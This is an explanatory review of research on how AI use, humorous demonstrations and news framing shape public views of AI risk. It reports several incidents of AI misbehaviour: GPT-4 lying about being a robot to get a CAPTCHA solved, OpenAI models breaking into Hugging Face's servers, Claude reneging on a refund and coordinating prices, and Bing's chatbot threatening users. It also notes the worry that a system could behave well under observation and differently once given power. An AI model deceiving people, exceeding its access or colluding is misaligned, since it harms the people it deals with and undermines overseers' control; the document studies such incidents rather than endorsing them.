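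Reading mostly favourable comments about AI raised workers' support for government use of algorithms by about 0.04 on the researchers' scale, while the estimated effect of working under an algorithmic boss was never above 0.01. Workers also changed their minds when the comments contradicted their earlier views.

A likely explanation is that people treat what happens to them as a private matter and don't connect it with public policy unless someone else does. A worker who loses $2 because of an algorithm may be annoyed with that employer but never think about algorithms in parole decisions, a connection the expert comments made explicit.

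Several differences could explain why ChatGPT changed views in the United Kingdom and the algorithmic boss did not in the United States. ChatGPT helped its users with what they asked, while the algorithm evaluated the workers. The British participants answered questions about AI in general, but the Americans answered questions about particular government decisions. The Americans also had several days to forget the experience before answering. If that delay explains the difference, the drop in concern among the British participants may have been short-lived. But the workers gave similar answers when the researchers asked them immediately after the task, which suggests that the delay alone doesn't explain it.

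### Short chats and a long panel

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a good experience with one chatbot spreads to opinions about AI as a whole. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, some of the study's 220 participants had a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5, and the others did not. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot and of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine. It did not reduce their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, or change how much they hoped AI would do for society.

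This looks like evidence against the claim, because advanced AI risk is a highly speculative subject, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect on fears about it. With 110 people in each group, it would miss a ten-point drop, the size found in the British experiment, about two times out of three. The result does suggest that any such effect is weaker than the effect on fear of the chatbot itself.

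The kind of use seems to matter too. In a laboratory experiment by Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (*Use matters*, 2025), participants spent three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it made them more accepting of AI, especially when they explored it with some guidance and had no practical task. This kind of exploration also encouraged solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems. Flaßhoff and colleagues warn that such exploration can lead to uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

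This finding fits poorly with the claim. The participants who warmed to AI the most expected great things of it, so they are very unlikely to have become more accepting because they thought it was weak. The effect was also stronger for exploration than for practical tasks, which are closer to the emails and recipes in the claim. If the finding holds more widely, someone who asks a chatbot about the future of medicine may come away more enthusiastic than someone who uses it to shorten a memo.

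In a third experiment, with 402 American adults in June 2023, some participants chatted with ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots for at least ten minutes before taking a survey. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports findings about personality and general attitudes, but not about the effect of the chat. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more familiar with technology had more favourable views, but they may have had those views before they first used a chatbot.

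People who use AI may have viewed it more favorably before they started. Researchers asked 5,899 people in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, first in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024. By then, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of these users had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who had still not used it by 2024. Researchers who compared the two groups only in 2024 could easily have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of using ChatGPT.

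The researchers surveyed the same people twice, so they could see who changed their minds. Among those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of ChatGPT users came to think the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 14% of non-users. Among people who already had a definite opinion, using ChatGPT did not clearly shift their views in either direction, but it made them less likely to become unsure. Trying ChatGPT seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds, mostly in AI's favour.

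The participants were mostly in their sixties, about half had diabetes, and the question was only about healthcare. They also chose whether to use ChatGPT, so something else may have changed their minds, such as a job that brought them into contact with other kinds of AI. Across the whole panel, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, although the trend was weaker among ChatGPT users. Using AI can therefore make people more favourable towards it even while the public as a whole becomes less favourable.

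### Knowing about AI without using it much

How often people use AI doesn't necessarily match how much they know about what it can do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey that separates the two. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, such as recommending films or running a successful company, and sorted respondents by how many they got right.

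| | High score (12–16 right) | Moderate score (8–11) | Low score (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once it is confirmed to be controllable and safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

Respondents with high scores used AI about as much as adults in general. Daily users resembled respondents with low scores. In both of these groups, 39% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, among the highest shares of any group. People who know what AI can do therefore appear to be more cautious about it and daily users more enthusiastic, as we would expect if the claim were true.

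These figures need careful reading because the sponsor wants stricter limits on AI and the quiz's scoring favours people who share the sponsor's worries. Respondents scored points for saying that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Someone already alarmed about AI would probably guess both right, so the quiz itself may create part of the link between knowledge and concern. High scorers were also older and better educated than average, which could explain some of their caution.

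Low scorers were less worried by AI's risks, but the row on curing diseases shows that they were also less impressed by its benefits. They may have thought less about the subject, or clicked through the survey without reading it, which would explain both their low quiz scores and their weak opinions on everything else. This is another reason the survey can't show that teaching people about AI's abilities would make them more cautious.

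*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) found a similar pattern in a better sample of 3,915 Dutch people. The survey asked how familiar respondents were with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots, how often they used chatbots for health questions, and how risky it would be to have computers make more decisions in healthcare. Those who were more familiar with AI thought it slightly riskier (a standardised effect of 0.068), while those who used chatbots for health questions thought it less risky (−0.106). These effects amount to between 0.1 and 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and few respondents used chatbots for health questions.

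More familiar respondents also expected computer decisions to be more helpful. As in the American survey, people who knew more saw both more benefit and more risk, which the affect heuristic would not predict. Perhaps knowledge gives people reasons to judge benefit and risk separately, while simply liking a handy tool does not.

The distinction between knowledge and use isn't equally clear everywhere. In an online experiment with 1,800 participants, people who were good with technology saw less risk in generative AI, and those less familiar with it tended to be more afraid. Seeing political content made with AI made participants more sensitive to AI's risks, especially those who knew less about it. Since all these links between knowledge and concern come from surveys taken at one moment, the safest conclusion is that knowledge and use are different and that researchers should measure them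 separately.

### Whether it is a mistake to worry less

Using AI can lower people's concern without misleading them, if they were too worried before. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a calmer view. Their "normal" technologies include important ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world slowly, as companies, laws and habits adapt to it, and they think people can stay in control of it along the way.

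Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention does little good or harm until organisations use it, and that organisations tend to be slowest to do so where mistakes do the most harm, as in hospitals. They therefore doubt that a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by following an instruction too literally. Such a system would have to work well on less important tasks before anyone gave it real power, and it would fail at those because it had so little common sense. They add that people can control a machine without making sure it has good values, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it, and building in ways to stop it.

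Everyday use of AI may serve as a safety test, in which millions of people give it small jobs and complain when it goes wrong, and companies fix the problems before trusting it with bigger jobs. A user who worries less after a few months may have replaced an idea from a film with accurate knowledge of a fallible tool. Schmidt and colleagues found some support for this. After a short chat with a chatbot, their participants feared it less and had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities.

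The main objection is that harmless use of today's systems provides little evidence about risks that arise only in more capable ones. If a harm occurred in more than about 0.6% of uses, a user would have less than a 5% chance of completing 500 uses without encountering it. Five hundred uses without an incident are therefore evidence that the harm is rare, but only for the system she used and the tasks she gave it. Similarly, Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, and the quiet decades since then are poor evidence about what it will do in the next century.

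How much should a clean record reassure her about advanced AI? Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that if a catastrophe is coming, 10% of today's users would notice something alarming in their first 500 uses, and that if it isn't, only 5% would. After 500 uneventful uses, Bayes' rule gives

P(catastrophe) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19.

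She should lower her estimate from 20% to about 19%. If early warnings were equally common whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, she should not change it. These numbers are invented. A large drop would be reasonable only if ordinary users would nearly always see warning signs of dangerous AI well in advance.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger would appear gradually, where people could see it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would, because people hand over power to AI systems step by step. Their critics answer that a sufficiently capable system might behave well in minor jobs and differently once it had more power, or might gain access nobody had decided to give it.

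The Hugging Face break-in offers some support to each side. OpenAI's models gained access to the startup's servers without first proving reliable over years of use. But nobody died, and companies can use ordinary security measures to make another break-in less likely. The incident was the sort of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. However, the public learned of it through the news and could not have learned of it through everyday use of chatbots.

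Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, a user's own experience is a weak reason to agree with them. Their argument depends on audits, monitoring and the caution of hospitals, none of which she sees when she drafts an email with AI.

The meaning of the British result also depends on what participants took "AI" to mean, which the question did not specify. Those who were thinking of ChatGPT as it was in July 2023 and stopped calling it a serious threat to humanity were correcting an error, because that system posed no such threat. But three office tasks gave participants almost no evidence about what companies might build over the next few decades. The ten-point drop probably includes both people who had learned something about ChatGPT and people who had applied what they learned to systems that did not yet exist.

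## How jokes, toys and small errands make an ability seem harmless

The tasks in the British experiment were ordinary office work. Companies also like to demonstrate AI through jokes, games and errands, and users share the funniest results. Trivial framing means presenting an ability in settings like these, which suggest that little is at stake.

An AI that can hold a convincing phone conversation with a stranger can book a haircut. It could also call a bank's helpdesk and talk someone into resetting a customer's password. Both calls require it to follow fast speech, cope with interruptions and sound like a person, but a botched booking means another phone call, while a stolen password can cost the customer her savings. A viewer who hears only the haircut call may judge the AI's ability correctly and still assume it couldn't do much harm.

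People can learn little from the setting of a demonstration about what a criminal would use the AI for. They can learn something about its reliability, since a company may stick to booking haircuts because its AI isn't reliable enough for anything more important.

### Why people laugh at things that are wrong

Jokes may be especially effective at making an ability seem harmless because, according to benign violation theory, people are amused when something seems wrong and all right at the same time. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack, and it stops being funny if the attacker seems serious.

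McGraw and Warren (2010) tested the theory in five small experiments. In one, a research assistant watched 73 people read about a man whose late father had told him to do whatever he wished with his remains. Some read that the man buried the ashes, and others that he snorted them. The snorting made 32% smile or laugh, compared with 8% for the burial. People who saw his behaviour as both wrong and not wrong were also more likely to smile or laugh (44%) than people who saw it only one way (13%).

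Two of the other experiments varied how benign an offence seemed. In the first, 36 students read about a man's indecent behaviour with his kitten, and 61% were amused when the kitten purred, compared with 28% when it whined. In the second, 40 students read about an obscene act with a supermarket chicken. Beforehand, some had plotted two points far apart on a graph, which was supposed to make them feel distant from the story, and 73% of them were amused, compared with 39% of those who had plotted two points close together. In 2012, however, Harold Pashler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments that used the same plotting task and found that the distance between the points made no difference, so the second result calls for caution.

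In both experiments, amusement rose but disgust barely changed. In the kitten experiment, 94% of students were disgusted either way, and in the chicken experiment, 86% and 83% were. The experiments did not involve AI, but they suggest that people who laugh at an AI's misbehaviour may still disapprove of it. Whether they will act on that disapproval is a separate question, which researchers have studied using funny warnings.

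### What happens when a warning is funny

Public service announcements usually try to upset people so that they will act. *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) compared these with funny ones. In the first study, people judged a social issue less important to solve after watching a funny announcement than after a matched one without jokes. For the second, the researchers worked with a non-profit that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. The funny announcements were less effective than a serious one at getting people to look for information.

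The matched announcements shared a topic but often had little else in common. The funny one about drunk driving compared it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear. In the serious one, police told a crying mother and child that the father was dead. Part of the difference in their effects could come from the distress in the serious one rather than the joke in the funny one. But some of the announcements without jokes were cheerful, such as a montage of children playing in the grass to promote adoption.

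In *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, Schiro (2016) showed each of 491 people one of 20 announcements. People liked the funny ones more (5.11 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale) and felt just as personally vulnerable to the problem described. Across four studies, Schiro found that an attempt at humour made the message seem less serious even when people didn't find it funny. But people tended to be more persuaded by announcements they liked, so a very funny one could make up for seeming less serious. If AI demonstrations work the same way, a playful setting could make an ability seem minor even to people who aren't amused.

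Schiro also cites a 2007 finding by Robin Nabi and colleagues that people discounted comic treatments of serious subjects as "just a joke". But the overall effect on persuasion seemed close to zero, perhaps because people also argue less with messages they enjoy. In *Humorous Complaining*, six studies of complaints in social media posts and online reviews, McGraw, Warren and Kan (2015) found that being funny helped people who wanted to warn or entertain others. But it also earned them less sympathy and made others less willing to fix the problem, because the joke suggested that the situation was okay. A funny story about an AI's mistake may therefore reach many people without persuading them that anyone needs to fix it.

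Jokes can also make a danger seem larger. Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar* describes a study in which climate sceptics watched a comic video and afterwards were more likely to believe in climate change and saw more risk in it. The most sceptical viewers changed their minds the most. The video made fun of the idea that every scientist in the world had joined in a lie, rather than the danger itself. A joke about an AI company's excuses might likewise raise concern, while one about a bumbling robot might lower it.

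At least two experiments have used jokes about AI, but neither result shows how dangerous people think AI is. In *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, Yeo, Su and colleagues measured how amusing people found comic images about AI and whether they wanted to engage with such content on social media. Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025) reports an October 2020 survey in which more than 2,000 Americans saw versions of a cartoon about how hard it is to design AI that allows for human error. Humour was associated with a better opinion of science and scientists.

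### Trust in medicine, language and dating

The closest evidence on how stakes affect trust comes from the American experiment that compared trust in AI advances with trust in other advances. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) classed medicine as high-stakes, and linguistics and dating as low-stakes. They thought people might trust AI more where mistakes would do little harm. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

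| Field | What the AI text was about | How much less people trusted the AI advance | Part linked to fear | Part linked to doubts about its benefit to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer in images | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Linguistics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | 1.22 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

People trusted the cancer detector most, relative to other science, and fear played a larger part in both low-stakes fields than in medicine. If low stakes made AI seem harmless, we would expect people to be most at ease with the chatbots.

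However, the experiment can't show that low stakes caused the distrust, because each field involved a different AI and a different comparison text. Readers may also have seen falling in love with a chatbot as serious. People can also distrust something because it seems pointless, even if they don't think it's dangerous. In dating, doubts about whether AI would benefit humanity accounted for far more of the gap than fear did. Even the figures for fear are tentative, since the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how afraid people felt.

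### Machines, tools and companions

Another experiment changed how researchers presented AI but not the technology. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each less than five minutes long. One presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions, but all three had the same narrator and introduction and similar graphics. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired.

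People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Their overall ratings were still higher when the researchers left out the capacities mentioned in the video. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern.

A few minutes of presentation can therefore change what people think AI is capable of. But the claim about everyday AI requires presentation to lower people's estimates, and Chen and colleagues did not find that effect. People who watched the video about tools, which is probably closest to how companies present an email assistant, credited language models with about as many mental capacities as people who watched nothing. Perhaps they already thought of chatbots as tools and learned nothing new from the video.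 The tool video did make people trust the models' answers more than the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). That trust could affect how they judge danger, but the researchers did not ask about danger.

### A haircut, a CAPTCHA and a shop

Three well-known demonstrations involved trivial tasks, and only one of them went down mainly as a joke.

At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played a recording of an AI called Duplex phoning a hair salon. The AI agreed an appointment time with the receptionist, and the audience laughed when it said "mm-hmm". Google's engineers explained in a blog post that Duplex could handle only a few narrow kinds of call, and that they had added hesitations to make it sound natural. The recording demonstrated an ability to hold a phone conversation with someone who apparently did not realise she was talking to a machine.

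The amazement soon turned to alarm. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes about technology, called it "horrifying" that the audience had cheered a machine for passing as human. Within days, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Critics were worried about deception, not about people losing control of AI. The errand may even have increased their alarm, because most people answer the phone and can imagine being the receptionist. Critics may also have overestimated Duplex, since Google told The New York Times a year later that human callers started about a quarter of its calls.

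A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out pictures of traffic lights, that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's March 2023 report on its language model GPT-4 described a safety test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

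Most people can solve a CAPTCHA in seconds. When GPT-4 got a worker to solve one for it, the underlying ability was getting a person to remove an obstacle and inventing an excuse when that person grew suspicious. The worker seems to have treated the idea of a robot as a joke, but much of the coverage treated the episode as a warning, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari later retold it as an example of how AI can manipulate people. Journalists had come across the story in a discussion of dangerous abilities, which probably influenced them more than the silliness of the task did. They paid less attention to the help GPT-4 had received from a researcher, who carried out its steps and gave it hints. In the same tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

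In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The project tested Claude's ability to run a business for weeks with little supervision.

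Claudius ran the shop badly. It let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss after an employee asked for one made of tungsten. It once announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In its account, published that June, Anthropic also pointed out that criminals could use an AI that earned money by itself to finance their activities. The coverage was mostly comic, and the technology website VentureBeat called the results "gloriously, hilariously bad". In December, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried a later version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give its stock away.

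The joke was soon out of date, because by the end of 2025 newer versions of Claude had largely stopped the original shop from losing money. In February 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business, where it made more money than earlier models. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, and coordinated prices with its competitors. Someone who still thought of Claude as the shopkeeper in the blazer would have underestimated both its ability and the harm it could do.

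People found it disturbing when Duplex and GPT-4 misled a person, but funny when customers fooled the AI in Anthropic's shop. This would fit McGraw's result with the kitten, where fewer people were amused when the behaviour did harm. But these are only three cases, picked because they became famous, and they differ in other ways too. For instance, OpenAI presented the CAPTCHA test as part of a discussion of risks, while Anthropic described its shop with some humour.

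### When early failures are endearing

Some people who fear advanced AI hope a small incident will alert the public before a large one happens. A pessimistic reply is that the first harmful behaviour will come from weak systems, so most of it will fail, and failed attempts tend to look clumsy or even sweet. A toddler who announces that he is sending his father to prison is funny because he can't do it and will almost certainly grow up to be a decent adult. A weak AI can't carry out its threats either, but nobody can be nearly as sure how its successors will behave.

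According to this argument, the company will fix the particular fault and people will get used to such stories, so it will no longer be news when a stronger system does something similar. Near misses are also ambiguous. Some people conclude that disaster was close, and others that the system must be safe because nothing happened.

An AI's failed attempts at harm can reveal a risk that people miss if they count only the harm done. As an invented example, suppose an AI attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, and 1% of its attempts succeed. In a million tasks it makes 1,000 attempts, of which 990 fail and ten do harm. If a more capable version tries just as often but succeeds half the time, it does harm 500 times. Anyone who had counted all the attempts, including the 990 funny failures, could have anticipated this increase. Better training might make the newer version try less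 often, in which case the old failures would overstate the danger.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a good test of the argument. In February 2023 it threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. People shared jokes and memes about it, using its internal name, Sydney. But the columnist wrote that the conversation had deeply unsettled him, and within days Microsoft limited the length of chats. The public evidently found it both funny and worrying, much as many of McGraw's participants were both amused and disgusted. The shorter chats also fit the prediction that a company will patch the behaviour and move on.

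The CAPTCHA case fits the argument less well, because people took it as a warning even though GPT-4 was weak by today's standards and its excuse was one a child might make up. Duplex also alarmed people, though it made no threat and did no obvious harm. The shop is the best example of an endearing failure, but people laughed mostly at incompetence, not at an attempt to do harm. Some people also dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, even though the models did not look clumsy.

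So people do pay attention to some early warnings that are clumsy or silly. But a comic failure may still make them less inclined to act on a problem, even when they notice it. The studies of funny announcements and complaints suggest this, but researchers would need to test whether it holds for AI failures.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only how trivial an AI demonstration was. Such an experiment would have to show people the same ability in different settings. Researchers could, for example, record an AI phoning a business, answering two objections from an employee and finding out whether an item is in stock. In one version the AI would call a bakery about a badger-shaped birthday cake, and in the other it would call a pharmacy about a heart medicine that someone needs urgently. Both calls would have the same length, objections and outcome,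 and neither would have a harmful purpose.

Half of each group would hear a humorous introduction and the other half a plain one, because an errand can be trivial without being funny. Another group would hear no call. The researchers should repeat the experiment with other abilities, such as writing software, to check that the result isn't specific to these calls. They should also ask participants how difficult each call seemed, because people who think the pharmacy call is harder may credit the AI with more ability for that reason alone.

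Afterwards, participants would estimate what else the AI could do and how dangerous more capable systems would be, and say how much oversight they want. Some would answer again a few weeks later. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, and about 1,600 in each to detect a difference of 0.1.

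If the bakery call lowered people's estimates of danger but not of ability, the trivial setting would be producing a hazard discount. If it lowered both, a capability discount might explain some of the effect. The comparison with people who heard no call is just as important. If people who heard the bakery call were as worried as those who heard nothing, and those who heard the pharmacy call were more worried, the bakery call would have failed to alarm people without making them complacent.

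## Which demonstrations and messages change minds about AI risk

The pharmacy call in that experiment might worry people more than the call about the cake, but some listeners wouldn't be worried by either. Suppose researchers show that an AI lied to the people testing it. Someone who knows a lot about AI and doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can look at the system's instructions and training and reply that of course it lied. Because the lie didn't surprise her, she sees no reason to change her mind. She can say this about any demonstration, because an AI is a program that does what its code, data and instructions lead it to do. The result also tends to look obvious afterwards, even to people who couldn't have predicted it.

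The Hugging Face break-in drew this reaction too. SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* calls it surprising but also expected, since engineers had built the system to act on its own. It quotes Rich Mogull, an analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, who wrote that the model attacked because "that was the most effective path to the goal we set". An optimist can read this as proof that the model only did its job, while a pessimist can read it as proof that a company set a goal without foreseeing the result.

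How much a demonstration should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour if AI is dangerous) / P(behaviour if it is not).

If a sceptic thought an AI had a 90% chance of lying in a demonstration whether or not AI is dangerous, seeing it lie should not change her estimate of the danger. If she had put the chance of a lie at 40% if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is not, seeing the lie should raise a 10% estimate of the danger to about 31%. But once she has seen the lie, she may sincerely remember having expected it, even if she didn't. Researchers can guard against this by asking sceptics to write down their predictions first. Better still, a sceptic and a pessimist can agree on an experiment for which they predict different results.

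### Doubts that a demonstration can and can't settle

People doubt the danger for different reasons, so a demonstration that answers one person may be irrelevant to another. Someone who thinks AI will never be good enough to do serious damage may change their mind when it finds an unknown flaw in a company's software. Someone who accepts that AI could do such damage, but expects a very intelligent system to be kind, needs to see it do harm that nobody requested. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent to destroy humanity and published its feeble attempts under the name ChaosGPT. That is no evidence that an intelligent system would be unkind, because the bad intention came from the user.

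The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence about intentions, since nobody told the models to attack the startup. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' safety limits for the test, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the models would have done the same with those limits in place. Fortune also reported that experts considered the incident far from the worst kind of misbehaviour they fear.

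Other people accept that AI could be able and willing to do harm, but trust companies and governments to stop it in time. No safe demonstration can settle whether they're right, because a demonstration is safe only if somebody is ready to stop it, and viewers who trust institutions will see what they expected. Similarly, a physicist could learn from the first nuclear test, in 1945, that the bomb worked, but not whether a government would drop one on a city.

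Real incidents provide some evidence about institutions. OpenAI took several days to notice the break-in, which should trouble anyone who assumes that companies watch their models closely. But the two companies then investigated it together, so the incident can also reassure people who trust them.

People can also agree that an incident was serious and draw opposite lessons from it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that models capable of such hacking could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident showed that no company could solve AI safety in secret, and called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. Someone who wants companies to stop building such models can cite the same incident.

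### How Bing's chatbot became news

Most people hear about a demonstration secondhand or thirdhand, and the story can change on the way. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large economic losses. It proposes that a signal about a risk passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, cultural groups and friends. These can strengthen or weaken the signal, first as they pass on the information and then as society responds. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) adds that the effects can spread far beyond the original event, as they did after Three Mile Island.

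Bing's chatbot, which threatened some of its users, shows how the stations work. Microsoft opened it to a wider group on 7 February 2023. On 15 February, Willison (2023) collected some of its strangest replies in *Bing*. He thought it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far, but he took his headline from one of its threats, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", so readers got both the humour and the threat.

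Willison (2023) writes in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, and a tweet by Elon Musk sent people to his earlier post, which had more than a million visitors by 24 February. He also made his first appearance on live television news. Kevin Roose, the columnist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife, wrote that he couldn't sleep afterwards (GeekWire).

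Microsoft tried to play down the problems with its Bing chatbot. Its post *The new Bing & Edge* said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give answers that were not "in line with our designed tone". The post also described people's use of the chatbot for "social entertainment" as a pleasant discovery. Microsoft then limited chats to six turns.

As the story spread, each new audience was larger and saw less of the evidence. Early users knew how their own conversations had gone, including the dull ones. Willison's readers saw a selection of the worst replies, and television viewers saw a few minutes about that selection. Retelling can also change the content. Jagiello and Hills (2018) mention an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial subject along a chain, and the risk became amplified as the message was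 passed on.

The coverage affected at least some sceptics, though it didn't always convince them that the chatbot was clever. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said that spring that he still didn't consider them truly intelligent. But he had become more worried, particularly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their systems so quickly and pushed Google to hurry as well.

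Social amplification is more useful for describing such an episode than for predicting one. If concern had died away after a few days, researchers could have used the same theory to describe that as attenuation. Applying the theory also requires an expert estimate of the risk to compare with the public's reaction. Most experts accept the same estimate for low-level radiation, but there is no agreed estimate for advanced AI, so nobody can say whether the reaction to Bing was too strong or too weak.

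### What frightening headlines and articles do

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else in the news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

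The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three positive results on average.

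The experiments showed no consistent sign that headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They seem to have seen a catastrophe as serious but unlikely.

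It is harder to say which discount the headlines reduced, because the capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person could give a higher rating because she thought AI was more capable or because she thought it was more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

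Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, varied the tone of the warning. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one focused hopefully on efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. About 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not significant.

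Her explanation is that readers found the frightening article less credible, while the hopeful one gave them more reason to think that regulation would work. This fits the data but is tentative, because only the articles were randomly assigned. There was also only one article for each tone, so some other difference between them could be responsible. She cautioned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

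In May 2024, another team gave about 3,000 Americans a definition of AI, either alone or with a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One article praised what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other warned about the same subjects. On a seven-point scale, the warning made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, and the praise made them 0.40 points more positive. The warning raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the praise didn't lower it.

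This last result doesn't fit well with the claim about everyday AI, because positive information improved people's opinion of AI without weakening their support for rules. In the British experiment, half an hour of using ChatGPT did weaken that support. Perhaps using a helpful tool reassures people more than reading about one. The comparison is loose, though, because the American team excluded anyone who rushed through an article, and the control group had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

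### Small changes and strange answers

Several widely shared results come from surveys without a control group, which can't separate the effect of a message from the effect of being asked twice. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, asked 500 Americans and Dutch people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or a video, and asked again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. All the participants saw a warning, and they could probably guess that the Observatory wanted a higher answer.

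AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests that people's estimates of AI risk are unstable. The research group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. People estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

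One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it was among the worst at raising their estimates, so people may call an argument compelling without changing their minds.

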